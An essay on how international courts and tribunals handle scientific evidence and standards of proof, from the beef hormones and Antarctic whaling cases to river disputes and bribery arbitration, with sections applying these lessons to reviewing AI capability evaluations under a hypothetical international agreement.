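A government accused of breaking an agreement may defend itself with its own scientific assessment, which judges are seldom qualified to redo. If they simply accept it, any government can escape a finding of breach by commissioning a report, but if they redo it, amateurs overrule specialists. The standard of review determines how much judges should defer to the government's assessment. Trade judges worked on this problem for a decade in a dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle, and the ICJ faced it in a case about Japanese whaling near Antarctica.

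### The beef ban and minority science

Many North American farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known in trade disputes, banned meat from cattle treated this way. The United States and Canada complained that the ban had no proper scientific basis. JECFA, an international committee of experts on food additives, had evaluated five of the six disputed hormones and concluded they were safe if farmers followed good practice.

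The EC wanted the panel to check only whether European authorities had followed the required procedure. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this "total deference", but it also thought panels were poorly suited to investigating the science afresh. Panels had to make an "objective assessment of the facts", but that phrase gives them little guidance. The rule that a health measure must be "based on" a risk assessment was more useful. The Appellate Body interpreted it to mean that the assessment must reasonably support the measure.

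This interpretation leaves governments considerable freedom. A government need not show that the risk exceeds any minimum size, but the theoretical uncertainty that science can never remove is not enough. It can rely on an assessment by another government or an international body. It can also follow a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected. The WTO's judges thought this especially defensible when the risk is life-threatening.

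The EC still lost, because its evidence was too general. Its studies indicated that the hormones could cause cancer, but not whether the residues in meat from treated cattle did. The most specific support came from George Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel. He estimated that of every million women in North America and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, one of them from eating meat containing growth-promoting oestrogens. The Appellate Body noted that this could mean up to 371 cases among the EU's 371 million people, though Lucier's figure was for women only, so about 180 would be closer. A government could reasonably want to prevent even that many cancers. But Lucier had not studied residues in meat, and the Appellate Body would not let his estimate outweigh the studies that had.

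The ruling on the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, is less satisfying. The United States and Canada submitted no assessment of it, saying the material they knew of was confidential. The panel therefore had almost no evidence on it, and the EC lost the point because it had no risk assessment.

### What a panel may check

The EC kept its ban, and in 1999 the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory duties with the WTO's permission. The EC commissioned 17 studies, and in 2003 it adopted a new directive that banned the hormone oestradiol-17β permanently and the other five, on which it considered the evidence incomplete, provisionally. When the two countries kept their duties, the EC brought a case of its own. A panel found that the new directive still lacked an adequate scientific basis.

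The WTO's Appellate Body reversed that finding in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008). It held that a panel must first identify the science the government relied on, and may then check four things.

| Subject | What the panel may ask | What it may not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Is the source qualified and respected? | Do most scientists agree with it? |
| Method | Is the work rigorous enough to count as legitimate science in its field? | Would the panel's experts have done it the same way? |
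| Reasoning | Is the reasoning objective and coherent, and does the evidence support the conclusions? | Are the conclusions correct? |
| Measure | Do the results sufficiently warrant the measure? | Should the government accept more risk? |

The panel had worked in the wrong order. It first asked six scientists for their views, then followed the majority or, where they were too divided, the opinion it found most specific and best supported. The panel's job was not to find out who was right, though this would have been a sensible way to do so.

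The mistake mattered most to the question of whether oestradiol-17β is genotoxic, meaning it damages genetic material. The EC believed it is, and that no dose could therefore be called safe. The panel investigated whether scientists generally accepted this. It should have examined the studies the EC cited and asked its experts whether those studies could support the EC's conclusion, even if the experts disagreed with it. One of them, Vincent Cogliano, had testified that neither side had demonstrated its position on a safe dose. Each side was interpreting the same evidence under a different assumption. Another, Joseph Guttenplan, thought the EC had thoroughly identified the potential for harm, although the evidence of actual harm was weak. The panel summarised both opinions without explaining why they did not help the EC.

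IELP Blog's *Administrative law tools and the mood of the Appellate Body decision* (2008) describes the ruling with a term from the American judge Felix Frankfurter, who wrote in 1951 that courts reviewing a government agency should respect a "mood" rather than rigid rules. The term fits because, although the four checks direct a panel's attention away from whether the science is true, words such as "coherent" and "sufficiently" leave much to the temperament of the people applying them.

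Ten years after the first ruling, the Appellate Body clarified the test but did not decide whether the ban was lawful, because the facts were too contested and the panel's analysis too flawed. The EU settled with the United States in 2009 and with Canada in 2011, each time by agreeing to let in more beef from untreated cattle.

### Experts who had written the assessment under attack

The Appellate Body also faulted the panel for consulting two of its six scientists, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis. Both had served on JECFA when it evaluated the disputed hormones. At its 1999 session, which set acceptable daily intakes for the three natural hormones, Boisseau was chairman and Boobis was one of two rapporteurs. The EC's assessment expressly rejected JECFA's approach, yet the panel asked both men to judge the quality of that assessment.

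Boisseau and Boobis had a large part in the case. Of the panel's 62 written questions, Boisseau answered 59 and Boobis 45, while none of the other four scientists answered more than 31. Boisseau repeatedly judged the EC's work against JECFA's conclusions, which was natural for someone who had helped to write them.

The panel had reasonably argued that it needed people who understood JECFA's work, that no one member is responsible for conclusions JECFA reaches by consensus, and that scientists are used to reviewing studies that contradict their own. The WTO's Appellate Body replied that people who join a consensus tend to identify with it, particularly if they chaired the meeting. It would probably have objected less if the panel had asked the two men only to explain JECFA's work, but it found that the panel had denied the EC a fair process by having them judge a direct challenge to that work.

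Other objections to Boobis and Boisseau failed. Boobis had received research funding from drug companies, but the EC had no evidence linking those companies to makers of veterinary drugs or the hormones. Boisseau had once spoken in favour of the hormones' safety, but as medicine for animals, not as growth promoters. The test was whether there were objective grounds for justifiable doubt about an expert's independence, and neither strong opinions nor a general connection to industry met it.

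A strict rule on independence makes it hard to find experts in a small field. The panel had found only six available people with extensive expertise in risk analysis, and at least one party had objected to each of them. The Appellate Body acknowledged the difficulty but held that it could not justify an unfair process.

### Whaling "for purposes of scientific research"

Members of the International Whaling Commission have had to observe a moratorium on commercial whaling since the mid-1980s, unless they objected to it. But the 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and to sell the meat. In the first season after the moratorium took effect for Japan, it started a research programme in the Antarctic that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 it launched a larger programme, JARPA II. Australia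 sued Japan in 2010, alleging that JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise.

Japan first argued that the Court could intervene only if its decision to issue permits was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted a stricter test, that the decision must be "objectively reasonable". It explained this test using the trade judges' 2008 wording about coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence.

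In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, decided in March 2014, the International Court of Justice asked whether Japan's whaling programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The judges would not consider whether the objectives were worthwhile or whether Japan had chosen the best way to pursue them. Officials' private motives did not matter as long as the research alone could justify the number of whales killed. But the Court expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision.

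Australia asked the Court to define scientific research by four criteria, which came largely from the ecologist Marc Mangel, one of Australia's experts. The Court declined because the criteria seemed to describe what Mangel considered good research, not what the convention required. It accepted that JARPA II broadly involved research and that some of the data could come only from dead whales. The case therefore depended on whether the research justified the number of whales killed.

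### Why 850 whales?

Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a season, roughly twice as many as in the last years of the earlier programme, plus 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. It said the increase was needed for new objectives, mainly studying the ecosystem and modelling how whale species compete for food.

The sample size depended heavily on choices that Japan hardly explained. One aim was to detect changes in the proportion of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. Japan's research plan gave the following figures, which assume that 90% were pregnant at the start.

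| Yearly change to detect | Whales per year in a 6-year study | Whales per year in a 12-year study |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| −1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| −2% | 348 | 45 |

Study length has such a large effect because doubling it doubles both the years of data and the total change to detect. The total sample required falls with the square of that change, so the number of whales needed each year falls by a factor of about 2 × 2² = 8. In the middle row, the total falls from 6 × 663 = 3,978 whales to 12 × 87 = 1,044.

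Japan chose a research period of six years for minke whales and 12 for fin and humpback whales. The Court did not consider either period unreasonable by itself. But the programme was meant to model competition between species, and at its six-year review Japan would have useful figures only for minke whales. Even 12 years would not have been enough for fin and humpback whales, because Japan planned to take only 50 of each a year. According to its own calculations, it needed at least 131 of each a year to detect one important change, in the age at which they mature.

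The catches were a further problem.

| Species | Target per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a season on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after two seasons with none | None |

Japan attributed its small catches to a fire on its main ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The Court accepted that sabotage might have reduced some catches, but in the two seasons before the incidents Japan cited, the fleet had caught only 505 and 551 minke whales. Japan also argued that smaller catches could still produce useful results if the research took longer or was less precise. This argument damaged Japan's case because it suggested that the target of 850 had never been necessary. Japan also had not revised its targets or objectives.

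The International Court of Justice also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by using more non-lethal methods, such as biopsies and satellite tags. When a judge asked for such an analysis, Japan cited a one-page summary of a 1997 disagreement and a 2007 paper about the earlier programme. The paper described lethal methods as more desirable because they could recover the cost of research. JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not relate to the programme's objectives.

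### The concessions of Japan's own expert

The parties called their scientists as witnesses and could cross-examine each other's. This helped Australia, because some of the most useful testimony came from Japan's expert, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe. He thought the minke sample was about the right size, but did not give the Court the calculations behind that view. He conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly, and had the impression that funding had influenced the sizes, although he saw nothing wrong with that. He called the six-year period "arbitrary" and the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived", partly because the ships could take only the smaller fin whales and so could not sample at random.

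Judges can rely on such concessions without choosing between rival scientists. The Court used the experts mainly to find points that neither side could still defend. Where the experts disagreed, for example over whether wax plugs from whales' ears give reliable ages, the Court called it a matter of scientific opinion and did not resolve it.

The Whaling Commission's own Scientific Committee was divided, so the Court could not simply have adopted its view. Sixty-three of the committee's participants had refused to take part in the 2005 review of JARPA II because the committee had not finished reviewing the earlier programme. Nick Gales, who also testified for Australia, said in the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* that committee members often dismissed criticism as political or as mere opinion, which made many scientists reluctant to take sides.

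The Court held, by 12 votes to 4, that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. It ordered Japan to revoke them and grant no more under the programme.

### Was the Court too strict?

The dissenters objected to the test itself. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014), Yusuf described reasonableness as a standard the Court had brought in from outside the convention. He thought the judges should have interpreted the convention and its rules rather than conduct a scientific review of the programme. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (2014), the Japanese judge disagreed with the majority about the convention's basic character and with the way they applied it. Völkerrechtsblog later treated his opinion as an unofficial guide to why the judgment had not convinced the Japanese authorities.

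Yusuf was right that the convention contains no such test, but Japan had accepted one very like it. The court also needed some test, because otherwise a government could exempt any hunt from the moratorium by calling it research. His concern about scientific review is harder to dismiss. The majority said it was not second-guessing scientists, yet it criticised sample sizes, time frames and publications, which is much of what a scientific reviewer does. The majority's best defence is that it mostly compared Japan's programme with Japan's own plan and calculations, and judges can make comparisons such as 50 against 131 without training in biology.

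Judges have a separate reason to defer to a state when the disagreement is really about how much risk to accept. In 2019, for instance, the WTO's Appellate Body overturned a panel's ruling against the restrictions South Korea imposed on Japanese seafood after the Fukushima nuclear accident. South Korea wanted to keep radiation in food as low as reasonably achievable, as well as below a fixed annual dose. The panel had in effect tested the restrictions only against the dose. A tribunal that does this changes the government's policy without acknowledging it, because it drops the part of the government's aim that it cannot measure.

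A tribunal can respect such choices and still reject weak evidence. In 2022, a WTO panel ruled against Costa Rica, which had restricted imports of fresh avocados from Mexico to keep out an infectious agent that damages avocado trees. Costa Rica feared that people would plant the stones of fruit they had bought to eat. It was entitled to protect its trees, but the panel found that it had not based the restrictions on an adequate risk assessment.

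Close review of a government's reasons also has a limit, because the government can respond by producing better ones. Payne (2014) noted in *Australia v. Japan* that the whaling judgment did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future research whaling. Japan returned to the Antarctic in late 2015 with a new programme, though its target of 333 minke whales a year was less than half the old one. It stopped hunting there only in 2019, when it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

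### Reviewing an evaluation of an AI model

A tribunal could apply the four checks to an AI evaluation without running its own tests. Suppose a trigger covers models that succeed in at least half of an agreed class of cyberattacks without human help. A developer reports that its model succeeded in 8 of 20 test attacks, or 40%, and concludes that the model has not met the trigger.

The testers may be well qualified and their methods sound, but the conclusion does not follow. With only 20 independent attempts, the 95% margin of error is about

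1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.21,

so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 61%. With 160 successes in 400 attempts, the range would narrow to between 35% and 45%, and the report would support its conclusion. The same arithmetic applies to an accuser. A report of 12 successes in 20 attempts gives a range of 39% to 81%, which does not reliably place the model above the line.

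The last check is whether the report supports the decision it is meant to justify. A sound test of today's model may justify releasing it but not training it for six more months, because the model will change in that time.

The whaling case suggests that a tribunal should compare the test plan with what the testers did. If developers had to file their test plans with the agreement's technical body in advance, a tribunal could see, for example, that a team had planned 400 attempts and stopped at 20. The team might have had a good reason to stop, such as a failure of the test system, but it should then have weakened its conclusions, which Japan failed to do. A tribunal should also be wary if the team's explanation changes between hearings.

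Two contradictory reports will sometimes both pass these checks. One competent team may assume that a model's failures reflect a real limit, and another that better prompting would overcome them, much as the two sides in the hormones case assumed different safe doses. The 2008 approach lets a government act on either view. That is tolerable when a government is protecting its own consumers, but it would be dangerous if each government could assess its own developers' models, because one that wanted training to continue could always choose the respected scientist whose view was most reassuring. An AI agreement should therefore have tribunals defer only to a technical body that the parties appoint jointly. That body would have to decide for itself whether the trigger had been met, under whatever standard of proof the agreement set, and a tribunal would review its finding using the four checks.

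The body would have trouble finding independent experts. Few people can design a good test of dangerous capabilities, and those who built the test in dispute understand it best. The hormones ruling suggests that the test's designers should explain how it works and answer questions about it, but should not judge a claim that it is flawed. METR, for example, could explain its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. If a government challenged that estimate, people outside METR should assess the challenge, and they should not include Anthropic staff who had worked on the underlying data.

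Evaluators should disclose payments from AI developers, free use of their models and any hope of future access, and the parties should be able to object before testing begins. These ties should not automatically exclude an evaluator, because most capable evaluators will have worked with some developer and a ban on all such ties could leave nobody to appoint. But a tie to the developer under investigation, or to a direct rival, would usually disqualify someone from judging the report. The parties could also train and pay a permanent group of evaluators, so that the body would not have to look for unconnected experts during a dispute.

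## Dams and pulp mills: proving harm that has not yet happened

A government that fears pollution from a neighbour's new factory wants to act before the factory opens, when there is no damage to measure. Waiting would bring better evidence, but by then the factory would be running. International courts require little proof of such a risk before holding that a state must study it and warn its neighbours. They require far more before finding that a state has caused harm, or before excusing a state that broke a treaty because it feared harm.

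### The smelter at Trail

In the 1930s a lead and zinc smelter operated at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments asked three arbitrators to decide on any later damage and on controls for the future. UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952), from a UN collection of arbitral awards, contains their decisions of 1938 and 1941.

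The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. Everyone agreed that the forests were in poor condition, but American experts mostly blamed the fumes, while Canadian experts mostly blamed insects, disease, drought, careless logging and fires. The arbitrators thought the experts honest but suspected that each side had overstated its case. They found the readings from automatic sulphur dioxide recorders more useful. Experts on both sides believed that surface winds carried the gas, but the readings showed that it often reached places many miles apart at almost the same time, which surface winds could not explain, so the arbitrators rejected the theory. They awarded $78,000, less than 4% of the claim.

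The arbitrators required different amounts of proof on different points. Once the United States had proved that fumes had injured crops and trees, it could establish the amount of the loss by reasonable inference, because an exact figure was impossible and insisting on one would have rewarded the polluter. But they held that a state that allows fumes to injure its neighbour breaks international law only if the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

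They took that phrase from a US Supreme Court case about harm that had not yet happened. New York wanted to block New Jersey's plan to discharge sewage nearby. Some experts expected foul smells and deposits, while others, equally reliable, were confident that the water would be clean enough. The Court refused to block the plan.

In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the United States had two advantages over a state that fears a first injury. The smelter had already done damage, and the two governments had asked the arbitrators to devise controls. Because of both, the arbitrators could act on a modest prediction. In 1941 they found no new damage since October 1937, but they still imposed lasting controls because damage "may occur in the future" without them.

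In 1938 the arbitrators also postponed setting permanent rules because they considered the data too poor. They had two scientists run experiments over three growing seasons, at Canada's expense. For the first summer they set a temporary rule that applied without proof that a particular field was about to be damaged. The smelter had to cut its emissions to five tons of sulphur an hour if, in daylight, a recorder six miles downstream showed more than one part per million of sulphur dioxide for three consecutive 20-minute periods and the humidity was at least 60%. It could increase them again once the reading fell to half a part per million.

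### Hungary's fears for the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. A power plant at Gabčíkovo would release water mainly when demand for electricity peaked, and a second dam downstream, at Nagymaros, would even out the surges. By the spring of 1989 the Gabčíkovo dam was 85% complete, but work on the Nagymaros dam had barely begun. Hungary suspended that work in May and abandoned it in October. Among other things, it feared that erosion below the dam would damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

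The treaty did not allow either country to stop work on its own. Hungary instead relied on necessity, a rule that excuses a state for breaking an obligation in exceptional circumstances. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the judges applied these conditions:

- A "grave and imminent peril" must threaten one of the state's essential interests.
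- Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect that interest.
- The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state.
- The state must not have helped to bring the situation about.

The Court readily accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but Hungary's own scientists had weakened the rest of its case. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences called the risk of building the dams as planned unacceptable, but admitted that it did not know enough about the consequences and that harm was not certain. The Court held that such uncertainties, however serious, could not by themselves establish a peril. It took "imminent" to mean immediate or close, which requires far more than a possibility of harm.

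The judges then added that a long-term peril might still count as imminent if it was already clear that it was no less "certain and inevitable" for being far off. If a dam were sure to ruin a city's wells in 30 years, for example, the government would not have to wait 29 years before acting. This rule is sensible, but instead of closeness in time it requires a degree of certainty that few environmental forecasts can reach. The Academy's committee thought a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was completed, so Hungary could have obtained the proof only by first building what it feared.

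The Court had good reasons to be strict with Hungary, which had asked to speed up the work only three months before suspending it. Hungary could also have protected Budapest in other ways, such as replacing lost gravel in the riverbed or, at greater cost, treating river water. And if a worrying scientific report were a sufficient excuse, governments could easily abandon inconvenient treaties.

But the Court's test does not require less certainty when the possible harm is greater. Suppose that losing a city's water supply would be 19 times as bad as needlessly abandoning a dam. The error-cost rule would then justify abandoning the dam at a probability of 1/20, or 5%. Under the Court's test, a government would still have to show that a distant danger was almost certain.

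### What Argentina had to prove

Argentina's request for an interim order in 2006 did not stop work on the pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river the two countries share. The Finnish company Botnia completed one of them, Orion, which began making pulp in November 2007 (Payne, 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). By the time of the judgment in April 2010, Argentina was arguing from measurements rather than predicting harm.

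A 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay requires each country to tell a joint river commission about planned works that might cause significant harm, then notify the other country and negotiate. Argentina argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection. It concluded that Uruguay had to prove the mill would do no significant damage. It also argued that the treaty placed an equal burden on both sides.

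In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice rejected both of Argentina's arguments about the burden of proof. It held that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the burden, and that nothing in the text divided the burden equally. It added that Uruguay should still cooperate by producing evidence it held. The ruling does not prevent other governments from reversing the burden in a new agreement. They could do so through an explicit provision, which Uruguay had argued was necessary for a reversal.

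Argentina then had to show that the mill had polluted the river, and the monitoring data did not support it.

| Argentina's allegation | Main evidence | The Court's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in the water fell below the permitted minimum | The samples in Argentina's own scientific report were all above it | Not proved |
| The mill released harmful amounts of phosphorus | About 15 tons in 2008, when all sources together released some 19,000 tons a year | An insignificant share |
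| The mill caused an algal bloom in February 2009 | The river already had high levels of nutrients from other sources | Link not proved |
| The mill added dioxins and furans, which are toxic compounds | No clear evidence connected an increase to the mill | Not proved |

Existing pollution can protect a new polluter by making its share look small. The Orion mill's share of the phosphorus was less than a tenth of one per cent, so even a large error in measuring its output would hardly have changed the result. A hundred similar mills, each with an equally good defence, would together have added about 8%.

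The Court found by 11 votes to 3 that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river. But it found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform the commission, notify Argentina and negotiate. Uruguay had authorised construction while the two countries were still supposed to be consulting. Argentina could prove this from dates and documents, without settling any scientific dispute.

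Argentina's victory had little practical effect. Uruguay's duty not to build ended with the negotiating period in February 2006, after which it could proceed at its own risk. The judges refused to order the mill dismantled because Uruguay had breached only procedural duties. The mill kept running, and Uruguay had to keep monitoring it.

### Scientists as advocates

Some of the scientists on each side addressed the judges as counsel, so the other side could not cross-examine them. This had also happened in the Danube case, where Howard Wheater, a hydrologist at Imperial College London and now a member of Argentina's delegation, had been one of Hungary's advocates. The International Court of Justice said it would have found the scientists more useful as expert witnesses, whom the judges and the opposing party could question.

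The parties also disagreed about whose reports were independent. Uruguay wanted the Court to give special weight to studies commissioned by the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, although the corporation was lending money to the project. Argentina wanted the judges to consider both the author's independence and the quality of the work. The Court saw no need to rank the reports in general and said it would determine the facts itself.

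Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma objected to this in a joint dissent. They thought judges could not properly weigh such complex scientific evidence without help. In their view, the Court should have appointed its own experts, as it did in *Corfu Channel*, or at least arranged for the parties' experts to be cross-examined. They also criticised the Court's practice of consulting scientists informally, because parties cannot respond to advice they never see.

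Their criticism is strongest for questions such as the algal bloom, which several causes could have produced together. It matters less for the phosphorus, since Argentina did not contest the figures. Court-appointed experts can also create problems, as the hormones dispute showed. Even so, a losing government would find it harder to dismiss a conclusion reached after open questioning. By the whaling hearings in 2013, the parties were calling their scientists as witnesses.

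### The road beside the San Juan River

In two cases that the Court decided together in December 2015, Costa Rica and Nicaragua each accused the other of damaging the environment and of failing to assess the risk first. Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River, which runs along part of the border. Costa Rica had built a road about 160 kilometres long that followed the river for more than 100.

The Court explained that before starting a project that might affect a neighbour's environment, a state must check whether the project risks significant harm across the border. If it does, the state must carry out a full environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the neighbour and consult it where necessary. A neighbour can therefore insist on an assessment without showing that harm is likely.

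Nicaragua's planned dredging was too modest to create such a risk, so no assessment was necessary. The road did create one, because of its length, steep slopes and proximity to the river. Storms or earthquakes could also send soil into the water. Costa Rica carried out studies later, but its duty was to assess the risk before building.

Nicaragua was much less successful in proving harm. It argued that any measurable damage to the river should count as significant, but the Court disagreed. The experts estimated that the road contributed at most 2% of the river's sediment, and the total naturally varied a great deal. According to the International Court of Justice's press release, *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), Costa Rica had violated its duty to carry out an assessment but no substantive environmental duty, and Nicaragua's dredging had violated neither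 kind of duty.

These results are consistent, because a risky project can still turn out to be harmless. If one in ten roads like this one seriously damaged a river, all ten should be assessed, but it would be wrong to find that all ten had caused damage. The drawback is that a state may skip the assessment and hope that no harm follows. As in Uruguay's case, the Court considered its declaration that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully a sufficient remedy.

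### Climate change and the problem of many causes

Climate change makes causation harder to prove because every country contributes to it and the worst damage is still to come. Two international courts have recently given advisory opinions on climate change. These are formal answers to legal questions and do not bind states as judgments do.

In May 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea concluded in an advisory opinion that states have a duty of due diligence to limit the greenhouse gas emissions that pollute the sea. Due diligence requires a serious effort but does not guarantee a result. The effort must be greater when more is at stake. According to IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations Under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change*, the Tribunal called the standard "stringent" because the harm could be serious and irreversible. Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS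 Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment* adds that states must use the best available science and take precautions even where the science is uncertain.

The Tribunal did not have to decide how to prove that a particular state had caused particular damage. EJIL: Talk!'s *“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* points out that the Tribunal said at the outset that it would deal only with what states must do, not with the consequences of a breach.

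The ICJ did consider those consequences in July 2025, in an opinion that the American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes was unanimous. IISD's *Highlights and images for 23 July 2025* (2025) reports that the judges emphasised the role of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. They treated its reports as the best available science and, unlike in the river cases, did not need to choose between rival experts. They could do this because hundreds of scientists had already spent decades assessing the evidence.

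The Court divided causation into two questions. The first is whether human-caused climate change is responsible for an event or trend, such as a heatwave or rising seas, which science can do a good deal to answer. The second is how far a particular state's conduct contributed to the damage, which a court would have to decide case by case. The judges accepted that the link between a state's conduct and the damage is weaker than it is for local pollution, but did not think it impossible to prove. Foster (2025) describes their approach as a sketch of a pathway for establishing causation. No state has yet had to prove both points, and the second would probably be much harder.

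A claim for compensation requires a causal link, but a finding of breach may not. A government that makes too little effort to control emissions can violate its duty of due diligence even if no one can trace a flood to that failure. The Court also held that whether a risk counts as one of significant harm depends on both the likelihood and the severity of the harm. This test is much closer to the error-cost rule than the one Hungary faced in 1997, but it governs a duty to take care, while Hungary's governed an excuse for breaking a treaty.

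### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

An AI trigger may concern what a model will be able to do after more training. Suppose the threshold is success in half of an agreed class of cyberattacks, and evaluators forecast that a model will succeed in 60% of them by the end of its training run. They know from earlier runs how far off such forecasts tend to be. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the forecast stays at 60%, the probability that the finished model will exceed the threshold is as follows.

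| Time left in the run | Typical error of the forecast (one standard deviation) | Probability of exceeding 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 20 percentage points | 69% |
| Three months | 10 percentage points | 84% |
| One month | 5 percentage points | 98% |

If the agreement required a danger to be "certain and inevitable", governments could not act until about the last month, when the model might already have crossed the threshold. The actual situation would probably be worse than the table suggests, because capabilities can improve suddenly and a new training method can make past errors a poor guide to future ones.

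A duty to assess and notify could begin much earlier, for example whenever a training run had at least a 5% chance of producing a model above the line. The developer would then have to test the model at fixed stages, report the results to the agreement's technical body and wait for a reply before continuing. If the model turned out to be harmless, the developer would have lost some time and money, but far less than if the run had been wrongly halted.

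A finding that a developer or its government has broken the agreement should require at least clear and convincing evidence, since it could lead to sanctions. That standard is practical if the duties concern past conduct, because no one would have to prove what the model was going to become. Whether a developer ran the tests, reported them and waited is a question about records, much like the questions on which Uruguay and Costa Rica lost.

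A forecast may justify halting a run even if the developer has obeyed every rule. The standard for halting should therefore depend on the harm a wrong decision would cause, not on how serious it would be to accuse someone of a breach. Under the harm figures used earlier, a halt requires a probability above 60%. The forecast in the table would meet that standard six months before the end of the run.

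The duty to assess would also need stronger consequences than it had in the river cases, or developers might carry on as Uruguay did. Training should pause at each stage until the technical body has reviewed the results, and the body should have a deadline so that it cannot block a run by delay. If a developer trains a model without the required assessment, inspectors could block access to the model until someone has tested it. Blocking access is much easier to reverse than dismantling a mill, and much less wasteful if the model proves harmless.

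Governments could also copy the temporary rule at the Trail smelter and agree on a test score at which training pauses automatically. The score would have to be well below the dangerous level, because pausing training doesn't remove abilities the model has already gained, whereas the gas dispersed within hours when the smelter cut its emissions.

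## Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan: inferring concealed corruption from warning signs

The governments in the river cases disagreed about the effects of a mill and a road that everyone knew existed, but the parties in a bribery case usually disagree about whether there was a bribe at all. The payer and the official both want to hide it, so investigators often look for warning signs, such as a huge fee for a consultant with no relevant experience. In *Metal-Tech Ltd. v. The Republic of Uzbekistan* (2013), three arbitrators at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, relied on such signs to find that a company had obtained its investment through corruption.

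### Why arbitrators struggle to prove bribery

Many treaties let foreign investors bring claims against a government before a panel of arbitrators. The arbitrators can ask the parties for documents and may draw conclusions if a party fails to produce them. But they cannot search an office, or compel a bank or a former employee to give evidence, as a prosecutor often can.

A government can investigate corruption on its own territory, but its findings may be unreliable. The officials investigating may be protecting colleagues who took bribes. The government also has a strong motive to allege corruption, because an investor that paid a bribe usually loses its whole claim.

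Corruption is easier for arbitrators to establish when someone confesses. World Duty Free agreed in 1989 to run shops at Kenya's two main airports and later claimed that Kenya had broken the contract. IISD's *World Duty Free v. Kenya* explains that the company's December 2002 filing revealed a covert payment to the former president, Daniel arap Moi. Its chief executive admitted handing over the equivalent of $2 million in cash. In ICSID's *World Duty Free Co Ltd v. The Republic of Kenya* (2006), the arbitrators refused to uphold the claim. They did not need to choose a standard of proof because the decisive evidence came from the claimant.

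EDF (Services), which had run duty-free shops in Romania, had no such admission to rely on. It alleged that senior officials had demanded a $2.5 million bribe and that it lost its business for refusing to pay. The arbitrators acknowledged in 2009 that corruption is "notoriously difficult" to prove, but required clear and convincing evidence because the charge concerned people at the top of the government. They refused to admit an audio recording of the alleged demand, partly because they doubted its authenticity, and found the remaining evidence far too weak. EDF had sought more than $130 million and lost on every claim (Whitsitt, 2009, *ICSID Tribunal Confirms that Allegations of Corruption Must Be Substantiated*).

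Some commentators saw the demanding standard as a diplomatic favour to Romania. The standard protects officials from false accusations, but it also benefits those who hide a bribe well.

### Metal-Tech's consultants

The Israeli company Metal-Tech processed molybdenum, a metal used to strengthen steel. In January 2000 Uzbekistan's cabinet approved a joint venture owned half by Metal-Tech and half by two state-controlled companies. In 2006 the government cancelled the venture's right to buy raw material. The venture went bankrupt, and its assets passed to the state-controlled companies. Metal-Tech began arbitration in 2010, seeking about $174 million, according to a presentation by the lawyer Vladimir Khvalei (2017).

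At a hearing in January 2012, Metal-Tech's chairman testified that the company had paid consultants about $4 million. Its records later showed about $3.5 million for three Uzbek consultants, Igor Chijenok, Uygur Sultanov and Victor Mikhailov, and $900,000 for a fourth man, named Ibragimov. The arbitrators found the payments to the first three suspicious for several reasons.

| Warning sign | What the arbitrators found |
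|---|---|
| Size | The three received seven times Metal-Tech's initial cash contribution to the venture |
| No link to work | The contracts required no proof of services |
| Lack of qualifications | Chijenok worked in personnel, Sultanov was a retired police colonel and Mikhailov's background was largely in pharmaceuticals |
| Official ties | Chijenok had worked in the president's office, and Sultanov's brother was the prime minister, who oversaw the venture |
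| Indirect payment | More than 92% went to companies in Switzerland, Uzbekistan and the British Virgin Islands |
| Timing | The last payments to two of these companies came in April 2006, the month Sultanov's brother lost his post as deputy prime minister |

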